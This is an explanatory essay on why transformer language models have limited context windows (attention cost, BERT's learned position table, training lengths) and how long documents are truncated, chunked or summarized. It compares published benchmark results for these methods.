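# Context-Window Limits in Transformer Language Models and the Problem of Long Documents

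## Why transformers have a limited context window

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process in one pass. A token is the unit of text the model reads, usually a word or part of a word. Almost every large language model since 2018 has been a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers have had limited context windows from the start. BERT, which Google released in 2018, could process up to 512 tokens, or about 380 English words. The GPT-3.5 models behind the first ChatGPT could process 4,096 tokens, and many 2026 models can process a million or more.

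A model cannot process a document longer than its context window all at once. The user has to cut the document, shorten it, search it for the relevant parts, or find a model with a longer window. This hardly matters for some tasks, but when the answer depends on how distant parts of the text relate to each other, the user's choice of workaround can determine whether the model answers correctly.

Three separate things limit the window: the computation and memory that long inputs need, the way the model encodes word order, and the length of the texts it was trained on. Attention is quadratic in input length, and popular explanations tend to give only this reason, but it does not explain why BERT was limited to 512 tokens.

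### Encoders and generators

BERT is an encoder. It takes a whole text at once and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token from the words on both sides. A small extra layer then turns those vectors into a result, such as a topic label or the span of words that answers a question. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens in each input, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the surrounding text.

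OpenAI's GPT models are generators. A generator computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The reply therefore shares the context window with the prompt. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model with an 8,192-token window. An application that reserves 1,500 tokens for the answer has 6,692 left for everything else, including the instructions, the earlier conversation and the document.

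### How attention works

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions, has 12. The two parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, built attention from three vectors per token. Multiplying a token's vector by three learned matrices gives a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the second affects the first, and the value is what the second contributes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

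Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, so it holds one score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the training process almost nothing to learn from. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

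The following example uses invented numbers but follows the real steps. The three tokens are "Ana", "says" and "she", dₖ = 4, and the query for "she" has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys.

| Key | Dot product with the query for "she" | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| says | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| she | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

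Attention's output for "she" is 0.67 times the value of "Ana", plus 0.09 times the value of "says", plus 0.24 times its own value. Giving most of the weight to "Ana" is how a transformer can connect the pronoun with the person it stands for. The layer makes the same calculation for "Ana" and "says", so three tokens need nine scores. A generator sets the three scores that would connect a token to a later one to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and leaves six scores. For n tokens, there are n² scores in an encoder and n(n + 1)/2 in a generator, so both counts grow with the square of the length.

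Real models run several of these operations in parallel in each layer. Each operation, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer.

Comparing every token with every other lets attention connect any two tokens in one step, whatever the distance between them. Earlier recurrent networks processed one token at a time and carried a running summary forward, so a connection between the first token and the thousandth had to survive 999 updates. Vaswani and colleagues gave this difference as a reason for their design, since distant relations are easier to learn when the path between them is short. They also noted that restricting each token to a neighborhood of r tokens would reduce the computation for long inputs, but information would then need on the order of n/r steps to cross a text of n tokens. Later work explored this tradeoff.

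### What long inputs cost

For a 512-token input, each attention head computes 512² = 262,144 attention scores. For a 4,096-token input, which is eight times as long, it computes 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million scores, or 64 times as many.

Besides computing attention scores, each layer multiplies every token's vector by matrices of fixed size, and this work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The matrix sizes that Vaswani and colleagues specify allow a rough count of the operations. In this count, d is the length of a token's vector, and each multiplication or addition is one operation.

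- Computing the scores takes 2n²d operations across all heads, and averaging the values takes another 2n²d. Attention proper therefore costs 4n²d.
- Producing the queries, keys and values and combining the heads' output takes four d × d matrices, at 2nd² operations each, or 8nd² together.
- The feed-forward network expands each vector to four times its length and shrinks it again, for 16nd².

Attention takes 4n²d operations and the rest of the layer takes 24nd², so the two are equal when n = 6d. In BERT-base, d is 768, so they are equal at 4,608 tokens, nine times the model's 512-token window. At 512 tokens, attention accounts for a tenth of the layer's operations. Doubling the window to 1,024 would have raised the number of operations per token by about 10%. Even at 4,096 tokens, a layer of this size needs only around 14 times the operations it needs at 512, compared with 64 times if the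 total grew quadratically.

Memory is a tighter constraint. During training, software has to keep the intermediate results of each pass until it has used them to adjust the model. BERT-base has 144 heads over its 12 layers, so a single copy of all the scores, at four bytes each, takes about 150 megabytes for an input of 512 tokens and 9.7 gigabytes for one of 4,096. The larger figure would fill most of the memory on a typical research graphics card of the period. Google's documentation for its BERT code reported that a 12-gigabyte card could train BERT-base on 32 inputs of 128 tokens at a time, 16 of 256, 12 of 384 or only 6 of 512. The card therefore held between 4,000 and 4,700 tokens at every listed length from 128 to 384, but only about 3,000 at 512, where the quadratic growth in the number of scores starts to have a noticeable effect. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers and a d of 1,024,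 not even one input of 384 tokens fit.

These figures mattered more to people who adapted BERT on their own machines than to Google, which trained BERT-large on 16 of its Cloud TPUs, specialized processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

Google's documentation warns that a batch of 64 inputs of 512 tokens is "much more expensive" than a batch of 256 inputs of 128 tokens, although both contain 32,768 tokens. The operation count above gives a difference of only 8% for BERT-base. Part of the gap probably comes from moving the scores in and out of memory, which the count ignores. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* explains that graphics processors sometimes spend more time moving data than calculating. Still, quadratic computation rises smoothly with length, so it is a reason to keep inputs short but does not by itself explain why the limit is 512 tokens.

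### BERT's table of 512 positions

The attention formula by itself does not account for token order. Shuffling the tokens leaves each token's output unchanged, so an encoder could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, which provides information about where each token is in the sequence.

Vaswani and colleagues computed their position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, which yield a vector for any position. They also tried a table of learned vectors, one per position, and got nearly identical results. They kept the waves because these might let the model handle sequences longer than any in its training.

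BERT represents each input token as the sum of three vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. The position vectors come from a table of 512 rows learned during training, so there is no vector for token 513. In *Increase max_position_embeddings?*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named schneeman describes running a 704-token text through a model with BERT-style positions. The software stopped with an error because it could not add 704 token vectors to 512 position vectors. Changing the maximum in the model's settings to 2,048 did not help, since a new setting does not create the missing rows.

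Su (2020), in *Hierarchical Decomposition Position Encoding*, calls BERT's table of position embeddings the root cause of the model's length limit and ranks attention's memory use second. That order seems right for BERT as released, because even a user with unlimited memory could not have gone past 512 tokens.

However, the table holds only 512 × 768 = 393,216 of the model's 110 million numbers, and a table for 4,096 positions would have added about 2.5% to the model's size. The version of BERT in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* lets the programmer choose the number of rows, with a default of 1,000. A longer table needs training, because the new rows start out meaningless. In *Fine-tuning BERT with sequences longer than 512 tokens*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, one user reported extending the table of a smaller BERT model to 1,024 rows and training it on 4,000 examples. The run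 took less than 12 gigabytes of memory, and accuracy rose by about 1%. A single run on one dataset is weak evidence that longer inputs improve accuracy, but good evidence that the architecture can handle them. Most later models replaced the table with encodings based on the distance between tokens.

### The lengths seen in training

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for a million steps. They used inputs of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, for the first 90% of the steps, then switched to 512 tokens "to learn the positional embeddings". The embeddings for positions 129 to 512 were therefore trained only in the final 100,000 steps. They chose this schedule to save computation, because the computation attention requires grows quadratically with input length. Google recommended the same schedule to others because the model needs long inputs mostly to learn positions, which it does fairly quickly.

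On this view, long inputs serve to fill in the table of position embeddings, and the relations between distant sentences matter little. That was probably correct for the tasks on which Devlin and colleagues tested BERT, which mostly involved single sentences, pairs of sentences and short passages. But it also meant that BERT got little training in connecting text more than a paragraph apart, and none beyond 512 tokens.

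Training length limits generators in the same way. Developers cut training text into sequences, and Raschka points out that a model cannot learn to predict a word from text in a different sequence. Longer sequences expose the model to more distant relations, but only if the documents contain them. A model whose position encoding works at any length may accept inputs far longer than those it trained on, but handle them badly without stopping or reporting an error. Raschka therefore distinguishes the maximum length a model accepts from its effective context, the length up to which it performs a given task well.

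### The early GPT windows

The number 512 probably came from OpenAI. The first GPT had a window of 512 tokens, and Devlin and colleagues wrote that they kept many of BERT's design choices as close as possible to GPT's so that they could compare the two methods fairly. They also made BERT-base the same size as GPT. *ChatGPT: Commonly Asked Questions* (2023), a student guide that draws on OpenAI's papers, traces how the window grew from there.

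| Model | Year | Window in tokens | Approximate English words | Scores per head, before masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 512 | 384 | 262,144 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 | 768 | 1.0 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 4.2 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 4,096 | 3,072 | 16.8 million |

The window doubled with each generation. The lengths are powers of two, which is another sign that developers chose them in advance, within the limits of their resources, rather than calculating a maximum from a formula.

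The last row's figure for ChatGPT is disputed. Understanding AI puts the original window at 8,192 tokens and cites an experiment, made days after the release, in which ChatGPT recalled more than a 4,096-token window should allow. Users on OpenAI's forum reported similar results. In *ChatGPT memorising verbatim more than 6000 tokens*, a user asked ChatGPT to remember a number and then summarize a text of 6,112 tokens. ChatGPT could afterward repeat the number and quote several parts of the text word for word. In *13,000 tokens back*, another user got ChatGPT to repeat the opening of a conversation of about 13,000 tokens.

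Neither a 4,096-token window nor an 8,192-token window can explain the 13,000-token result. If the user counted correctly, the ChatGPT application must have supplied the early text some other way, for instance by selecting old messages and resending them with the new prompt. A reply in the 6,000-token thread describes the application as doing this. Recall in the chat application is therefore poor evidence about the model's window. Test results also varied. In the student guide's test, ChatGPT was asked to remember the word "ampersand" and could not recall it after 4,098 tokens of filler.

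OpenAI's figures indicate a context window of 4,096 tokens, and the figure of 8,192 rests on a faulty inference from recall. Packt's *Choosing GPT models for your use cases* reproduces OpenAI's model list from March 26, 2023, which gives 4,096 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version. Microsoft (2023) wrote in August that the default for GPT-3.5 was originally 4,096. OpenAI's page for a related model, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, still shows the same number. PC Guide's *Does Chat GPT have a word limit?* reports OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT could refer back to at most 3,000 words (4,000 tokens) of a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page now describes a later version with a window of 16,385 tokens and a maximum reply of 4,096.

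### What fits, and what depends on the whole

AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* reports OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. We can use this ratio to compare the early windows with ordinary documents. The first three document lengths below are round numbers for illustration. The fourth is the length of a real document that the legal blog e-Discovery Team tried to analyze with GPT-4, taken from a federal case in New York.

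| Document | Words | Tokens | Pieces of 512 tokens | Pieces of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 800 | 1,100 | 3 | 1 |
| Commercial contract | 10,000 | 13,300 | 27 | 4 |
| Novel | 80,000 | 107,000 | 209 | 27 |
| Court document, 550 pages | 120,000 | 160,000 | 313 | 40 |

BERT's context window was too small for an ordinary news story. GPT-3.5's could hold the story and an answer, but not a long contract. The blog's author gave GPT-4 the court document in small pieces, without success, and called the model the worst associate he had ever had. A million-token window in 2026 would hold six copies of the same document.

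How much a reader loses by working in pieces depends on the question. Some questions require knowledge of whole-document structure, meaning the relations between distant parts of a text, such as who is who, how sections depend on each other, or whether a late event contradicts an early one.

Suppose a long magazine article introduces Ruth Okafor, a factory's former head of safety, in its second paragraph. About 2,000 words later, after mentioning two other women, it includes the sentence "She had signed the report herself." To know who signed the report, a reader has to connect "she" with a name several pages back. In linguistics, coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. A model that receives only the last third of the article gets the pronoun but not Okafor's name, and may well connect "she" with the wrong woman.

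A model that sees only part of a contract can misread it. For example, clause 4 might let the supplier end the agreement after a "Material Breach" by the customer, while clause 31, forty pages later, defines Material Breach to exclude late payment. Clause 4 is clear on its own, so a model that has only that clause in its window will confidently say that a customer who pays late can lose the contract. Raschka mentions definitions spread across a contract, and programs in which one file depends on another, as cases that justify a longer input.

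Or suppose chapter 3 of a novel establishes that a servant cannot read, but in chapter 28 the servant finds a letter and reads it. An editor would want to know about the contradiction, but neither chapter is wrong on its own, and nothing in chapter 28 suggests that anything earlier needs checking.

Finding one fact in a long text is a different kind of task. The question "How many days' notice must the tenant give?" is answered by one sentence of the lease, and it shares enough words with that sentence to make it easy to search for. A model can answer from any window that contains the sentence, however long the lease is. The "ampersand" test was of this kind, and so are many of the demonstrations that companies offer for long windows. Success on such tests is weak evidence about how a model would handle the servant and the letter. Raschka similarly thinks hidden-fact tests reveal little about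 a model's ability to summarize a long report or reason across several documents.

Length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A question about a novel may need only one line of it, while a question about a six-page contract may need every clause. Difficulty depends on whether the answer draws on passages that are far apart, and whether anyone can identify those passages in advance. When two such passages are both in the window, full attention computes a score for every pair of tokens between them, so the model can connect them directly. When the text is cut between them, the model can't compute those scores. Any connection between clauses 4 and 31 of the contract must then reach the model by some other means, such as a summary, a note or a search result, and a person or program must first recognize that it is worth passing on.

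## The case for splitting or shortening the document

Many tasks do not depend on connections between distant passages. An article about a badminton match mentions players, courts and scores from beginning to end, and a reader could file it under sports after two sentences. If most tasks are like this, a short window is a minor inconvenience that simple preprocessing can handle.

People who favor splitting or shortening documents usually have document classification in mind, the task of assigning labels such as a topic, a genre or a legal category to a whole text. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (Kokate, Sarnaik and colleagues, 2025) calls using the full document "often redundant" because a subset of the sentences typically carries the information that decides the label. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*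 (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) goes further by testing whether small portions picked at random are enough. Cabrera-Diego built the classifier for Jus Mundi, a legal-technology company that wanted to keep its files away from outside AI services and run the software on ordinary processors.

*Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022) sorts the standard approaches into four groups: truncation, selecting key sentences, combining chunks, and efficient attention, which allows a longer input by comparing fewer pairs of tokens. The first three don't change how attention works. To see what each does, suppose a document has 5,120 tokens (about 3,800 words) and the model's window holds 512.

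### Keeping part of the text

Truncation keeps the first 512 tokens of a document and discards the rest, even when that is 90% of the text. In BERT, only 510 of those tokens can be text, because special markers take up two positions. Truncation works when writers put the main point first.

Users may never notice that a model has read only part of a long document. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) examines a model that answers set questions about a text, such as how urgent it is, and ignores everything after the first 512 tokens. The software sets a flag when this happens, but the answer itself shows no sign of it, and the model's probabilities are hardly lower than usual. The model also depends heavily on the opening of the text. It scored 60.5% when the decisive evidence came at the start and 38.4% when 100 tokens of boilerplate preceded it. A window of 2,048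 tokens did not fix this, so truncation was not the cause.

Another way to shorten a document is to keep the head and the tail, for example 256 tokens from each end, and drop the middle. *FirstPass* (2026), a system that predicts editorial decisions on scientific papers, gives 55% of its 12,288-token limit to the head and 45% to the tail. The head holds the abstract, introduction, methods and early results, and the tail holds the latest exchange with the reviewers. About a third of the inputs were too long and lost their middle. The longest, at 31,441 tokens, lost more than 19,000.

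Selecting key sentences requires searching the whole document. CogLTX (Ding et al., 2020) trains two BERT models together, one to pick out the important sentences and the other to classify the document from those sentences alone.

Kokate and colleagues use word counts instead of a second model. Their method treats each sentence as if it were a small document and gives each word in it a score called TF-IDF:

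score of a word = (its share of the words in the sentence) × log(N / (1 + number of sentences containing it))

where N is the number of sentences in the article. Take an article of 20 sentences. A word that appears once in a ten-word sentence and nowhere else scores 0.1 × log(20/2) = 0.23, using natural logarithms. A word that appears in 19 of the sentences scores 0.1 × log(20/20) = 0. Adding up the word scores gives the sentence's score, which one version of the method also adjusts for sentence length. The program then keeps the highest-ranked sentences.

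Kokate and colleagues tested shortening on news articles in Marathi, an Indian language. A BERT model classified 94.7% of the full articles correctly. Ranked sentence selection removed more than half the input and reduced the time per prediction by 43%, while lowering accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points. Using the opening sentences worked less well than ranked selection but better than choosing sentences at random, and using the closing sentences worked worst. News is a favorable case for shortening because reporters rarely leave the subject of a story until the end.

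Cabrera-Diego's legal files are a harder test. The program splits each file into paragraphs, cuts long paragraphs into chunks of at most 128 tokens, and draws a random sample of chunks. It passes these in their original order through an encoder and then a small recurrent network. The model had to choose among 18 types of document, such as treaties, contracts and witness statements. With 62 chunks, its median F-score over 30 runs was 0.898. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. With 20 chunks, or at most 2,560 tokens, the score was only slightly lower, at 0.871. This result is better evidence for the hypothesis, because half the files have 62 paragraphs or fewer, so 62 chunks cover much of a typical file.

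### Processing the text in pieces

The remaining methods use all of the text, but not all at once. The simplest method cuts our document into ten chunks of 512 tokens. A cut can fall in the middle of a sentence, so many programs let neighboring chunks overlap. *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents* (Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 14 tokens and a window of eight, where the first window covers tokens 1 to 8 and the second covers tokens 7 to 14. The real windows in the paper held 8,192 tokens, with an overlap of 512 for training on legislation and 1,024 for finding legal entities. In our document, an overlap of 128 tokens would raise the number of chunks from 10 to 13.

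The program then has to combine the results. It can classify each chunk separately and combine the answers. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) suggests doing this even for articles that fit in the window, because models may judge short passages better when the criteria are subtle. The program can also average the chunks' vectors, as *EpiLens* (2026) does for epidemiology papers longer than 8,192 tokens. An average gives every chunk the same weight, so one decisive chunk among 20 irrelevant ones may hardly affect it.

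ToBERT, which Pappagari and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a second network to do the combining:

1. Cut the document into chunks of 200 tokens, which makes 26 chunks in our example.
2. Run BERT on each chunk and keep one vector for the whole chunk.
3. Feed the 26 vectors, in order, to a small second transformer, whose attention compares chunks with each other.
4. Classify the document from the second transformer's output.

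The second transformer can learn that a certain label usually fits documents with one kind of passage near the start and another near the end. But each vector has to represent 200 tokens, and BERT computes it from those tokens alone. If a detail in chunk 3 matters only because of something in chunk 20, the vector for chunk 3 may not preserve it.

Jaiswal and Milios (2023), in *Breaking the Token Barrier*, keep a vector for every token instead. Their ChunkBERT runs BERT on chunks of 128 tokens and joins the resulting vectors into one sequence. It then slides 300 learned filters, each three to five tokens wide, along the sequence and records each filter's strongest response, so a text of any length becomes 300 numbers. The filters can detect an informative phrase anywhere in the document, but because none spans more than five tokens, they cannot match a name on page 1 with a pronoun on page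 8.

For generators, the usual method is to summarize each chunk and then merge the summaries. Suppose a model with a 4,096-token window has to process the 107,000-token novel from the earlier table. Splitting the novel into chunks of 3,500 tokens, which leaves room for instructions and a reply, produces 31 chunks. If the model reduces each chunk to 100 tokens, the summaries total 3,100 tokens and fit in one final prompt. At 300 tokens each, they would total 9,300 and need another round of summarizing first. Cabrera-Diego describes a 2023 system by Trautmann that works this way on legal documents. It summarizes the chunks recursively, then gives a language model the final summary along with a few examples summarized the same way.

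Unlike truncation, a summary can preserve a connection between distant passages, but the model must select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. In the novel from the previous section, a good 100-token summary of chapter 3 could easily omit that the servant cannot read.

### What splitting cuts

Splitting the 5,120-token document into ten chunks of 512 keeps about 10% of its token pairs, because each token can be compared with only 511 others, instead of 5,119 under full attention. In general, k equal chunks keep about 1/k of the pairs. Truncating the document to 512 tokens keeps only about 1%, because it also removes all pairs within the other nine chunks. Keeping 256 tokens from each end also keeps about 1%, but about half of those pairs connect the beginning of the document with its end.

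Splitting a document into chunks mostly separates pairs of tokens that are far apart. If two tokens are D positions apart and each chunk holds c tokens, they share a chunk only when the earlier one is among the chunk's first c − D tokens. The earlier token is equally likely to be at any of the c positions, so the probability that the pair stays together is 1 − D/c, which reaches zero when D equals c.

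If consecutive chunks of c tokens overlap by o tokens, any two tokens up to o apart share at least one chunk. Two tokens separated by a larger distance D, still below c, share a chunk with probability (c − D)/(c − o). Overlap therefore protects sentences near a cut, but it doesn't help with tokens that are a full chunk apart.

| Distance between two tokens | Chunks of 512 | Chunks of 512, overlap of 128 | Chunks of 4,096 |
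|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 128 | 75% | 100% | 97% |
| 256 | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 500 | 2% | 3% | 88% |
| 2,700 | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the magazine article about the factory, roughly 2,700 tokens separate Ruth Okafor's name from the sentence about the signed report. No 512-token chunk can contain both, and a 4,096-token chunk has about a one-in-three chance of containing both.

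Splitting a document saves computation and memory by removing pairs of tokens from attention. Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2020) calculate in *TopicBERT for Energy Efficient Document Classification* that splitting a text into p parts divides the attention work per part by p² and the total by p. Jaiswal and Milios report that ChunkBERT needs 6.25% of BERT's memory, which is the ratio of 128² scores to 512². That figure holds if the program processes one chunk at a time. Processing all 32 chunks of a 4,096-token document together requires twice as many attention scores as a single 512-token input, but only 1/32 as many as full attention over the document.

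A missing pair does no harm if the task never needed it, so a 90% loss of pairs is a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that partitioning loses information that helps distinguish classes. They compensate with a topic model, a small network that compresses the word counts of the whole document into a short vector, which is combined with BERT's vector for each part. On IMDb movie reviews, plain BERT scored 0.931 with inputs of 512 tokens, and the combined model scored 0.936 with parts of 256 tokens. With parts of 64 tokens, the combined model scored 0.909 and took longer to train than plain BERT.

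Chaudhary and colleagues overstate their method when they write that it still models all dependencies between the parts. From word counts, a model can tell that an article is about a factory and a safety report, which is enough for a topic label. But the counts omit word order, so the model can't tell from them who signed the report.

### The 2022 comparison

By 2022, researchers had published many methods for long documents but had rarely tested them against each other or against plain truncation. Park and colleagues ran one model from each family on the same six datasets. They used truncated BERT as the simplest approach, ToBERT for chunking, and CogLTX for key-sentence selection. They also tested Longformer, which accepts 4,096 tokens and compares most tokens only with their neighbors.

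"Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers" introduces two simple methods. Both run BERT once on the document's first 512 tokens and again on up to 512 tokens of its other sentences, then classify the document from the two resulting vectors. One method chooses the extra sentences with TextRank, a standard ranking algorithm, and the other chooses them at random.

Hyperpartisan contains news articles, some of them extremely one-sided. 20NewsGroups has 20 topics, EURLEX has European Union laws with 4,271 possible labels, and Book Summary has plot summaries with 227 genres. Park and colleagues made the other two datasets by altering existing ones. Inverted EURLEX reverses the order of each law's sections, which moves the most informative ones, the header and recitals, to the end. Paired Book Summary joins two plot summaries, and the model must identify the genres of both.

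The table shows accuracy for Hyperpartisan and 20NewsGroups and an F-score on a scale of 0 to 100 for the rest. The scores are averages over five runs, except ToBERT's score on 20NewsGroups, which Park and colleagues took from Pappagari and colleagues because ToBERT ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Mean tokens | Over 512 tokens | BERT | BERT + TextRank | BERT + random | Longformer | ToBERT | CogLTX |
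|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan | 744 | 53% | 92.00 | 91.15 | 89.23 | **95.69** | 89.54 | 94.77 |
| 20NewsGroups | 369 | 15% | 84.79 | 84.99 | 84.65 | 83.39 | **85.52** | 84.63 |
| EURLEX | 708 | 51% | 73.09 | 72.87 | **73.22** | 54.53 | 67.57 | 70.13 |
| Inverted EURLEX | 708 | 51% | 70.53 | 71.30 | **71.47** | 56.47 | 67.31 | 70.80 |
| Book Summary | 574 | 39% | 58.18 | 58.94 | **59.36** | 56.53 | 58.16 | 58.27 |
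| Paired Book Summary | 1,149 | 76% | 52.24 | 55.99 | 56.58 | **57.76** | 57.08 | 55.91 |

The more elaborate models also cost more to run. Park and colleagues measured this on Hyperpartisan, with truncated BERT as the unit.

| Model | Training time | Time to classify | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 16 GB |
| BERT + TextRank | 1.96 | 1.96 | 16 GB |
| BERT + random | 1.98 | 2.00 | 16 GB |
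| Longformer | 12.05 | 11.92 | 32 GB |
| ToBERT | 1.19 | 1.70 | 32 GB |
| CogLTX | 104.52 | 12.53 | under 16 GB |

Park and colleagues concluded that complex models did not consistently outperform simple ones, and the table supports this. Adding random sentences gave the best score on three of the six datasets. Longformer won on Hyperpartisan, but that test set has only 65 articles, so its lead over BERT is two or three articles.

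But truncation removed little or nothing from many of these documents. An EURLEX document of average length loses only its last 196 tokens, and nearly half the documents lose none. Park and colleagues checked this by scoring only the documents with more than 512 tokens, and the ranking hardly changed. That does not fully answer the objection, because the check still counts a 700-token document as long, though truncation leaves most of it intact.

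Longformer's input on EURLEX includes everything that BERT receives, so extra text alone should not lower its score by 18.56 points. Park and colleagues note that Longformer trained poorly at the usual learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. For Longformer alone, they used a rate of 0.005, which is 100 times the highest rate they tried for the other models. The low score probably reflects a failure to train Longformer well on a task with thousands of labels, so it is poor evidence that longer inputs hurt performance.

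Results on the two altered datasets show how document structure affects these methods. Reversing the EURLEX sections lowered truncated BERT's score by only 2.56 points, less than expected, partly because the shorter laws still fit entirely in its window. The methods that sample sentences from the entire text did best. On the paired summaries, BERT came last because a first summary of average length fills the window and leaves no room for the second.

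Even so, random sentences recovered almost four-fifths of Longformer's lead over BERT on the pairs, because the task requires information from both summaries but doesn't require connecting them. A program could classify each summary separately and list all the genres. None of the six datasets contains a question like the one about the servant and the letter, so Park and colleagues' results support short windows for labeling documents but don't show whether they are enough for other uses.

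Jaiswal and Milios later ran ChunkBERT on the long documents in the same collection. It averaged 70.51 over the six datasets, compared with 70.02 for BERT with random sentences, 69.42 for truncated BERT and 64.81 for Longformer. ChunkBERT's lead over BERT with random sentences is small, and the two EURLEX scores lower Longformer's average.

### Newer encoders and longer documents

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms the finding for topic labels on moderately long texts, but it does not hold for some kinds of label or for documents many times longer than the context window.

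*Beyond Token Limits* (Sebők, Kovács and colleagues, 2025) classified laws, speeches and news reports in five languages by policy area, such as health or education. The test set contained 40,000 texts, all of at least 512 tokens. Longformer did about equally well whether its input was cut at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and a larger model with a 512-token window beat a Longformer that received 2,048. The choice of training texts also mattered more than the window. A short-window model scored 0.69 on long texts after training only on short ones, and 0.76 after training on a mixture. A policy area usually becomes obvious within the first page, so these results fit the view that most of the text is redundant.

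*Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of window length. ModernBERT is a redesign of BERT with a window of 8,192 tokens, in which every third layer uses full attention and the others compare only nearby tokens. Perełkiewicz and colleagues trained Polish versions with windows of 512 and 8,192 tokens. Each pair has the same architecture and size, but the long-window version received additional training on long texts. The scores below are for the smaller model, averaged over five runs.

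| Task | Mean tokens | 512-token window | 8,192-token window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of banking texts | 548 | 87.29 | 87.16 | −0.13 |
| Subjects of EU laws (EURLEX) | 2,258 | 79.31 | 79.61 | +0.30 |
| Manipulation in news | 1,156 | 67.11 | 68.03 | +0.92 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 1,244 | 92.05 | 94.40 | +2.35 |
| US Supreme Court: area of law | 5,534 | 82.81 | 84.48 | +1.67 |
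| US Supreme Court: liberal or conservative decision | 5,534 | 70.74 | 77.79 | +7.05 |
| Human rights cases: articles allegedly violated | 1,454 | 61.42 | 68.01 | +6.59 |
| Human rights cases: articles found violated | 1,454 | 59.29 | 65.27 | +5.98 |
| Checking a claim against a plot summary | 1,057 | 83.71 | 90.22 | +6.51 |

The longer window raised scores by an average of 0.86 points on the first four tasks, which come from existing test collections, and by 5.56 points on the other five. Perełkiewicz and colleagues chose or built those five to distinguish models with short windows from models with long ones, so the larger gain is not typical of long documents in general. A longer window made almost no difference on EURLEX, which also supports the suspicion about Longformer's training.

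The two Supreme Court tasks use the same documents. Reading the full opinion adds less than two points when the task is to identify the area of law, and seven when it is to identify which way the court decided. In an opinion, the subject appears early and the outcome mostly later. The effect of truncation therefore depends on where the answer appears in the text, even when the length is the same.

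In the claim-checking task, a language model wrote a short claim about each plot, preferably about the second half, and then falsified half of the claims. The truncated model's input often lacked the relevant passage, yet the model scored 83.71, compared with 50 for guessing. Either the first 512 tokens contained more of the evidence than intended, or the false claims had a detectable style. Either problem would make the benefit of reading the whole summary look smaller than it is.

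Truncation does worse on the Supreme Court opinions in Stammbach and Henderson's *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026). The English opinions average about 8,000 tokens, so a 512-token window covers about 6% of a typical one. Stammbach and Henderson trained six models to sort the opinions into 14 areas of law, and all six scored 1.3 to 8.5 points higher with 8,192 tokens than with 512. The standard smaller ModernBERT gained the most, rising from 56.8 to 65.3 on one of the two measures. A larger version with extra training on court opinions scored 67.0 with 512 tokens and 69.3 with 8,192. As in Sebők and colleagues' tests, a better model with a short window beat a weaker one with a long window.

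The evidence for combining chunks is stronger than the evidence for truncation. *Skim-Aware Contrastive Learning for Efficient Document Representation* (2025) reports that models combining chunks outperformed Longformer on human rights cases, Supreme Court opinions and hospital records, but not on EURLEX, where the texts are shorter. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared three encoders for predicting human rights violations. LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model trained on legal text and applied to 512-token chunks with attention between them, outperformed ModernBERT and a legal version of Longformer. ModernBERT had no special legal training, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of chunking.

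The speed argument for short inputs has weakened. In the speed tests in *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), with 512-token inputs, BERT processed 98,100 tokens a second, ModernBERT 76,200, and Longformer 55,500. ModernBERT still processed 71,100 tokens a second with 8,192-token inputs. At these speeds, ModernBERT takes about 0.12 seconds to classify a full 8,192-token document, while BERT takes about 0.005 seconds to classify the first 512 tokens. This 22-fold difference matters when classifying a hundred million documents, but hardly at all when classifying a thousand.

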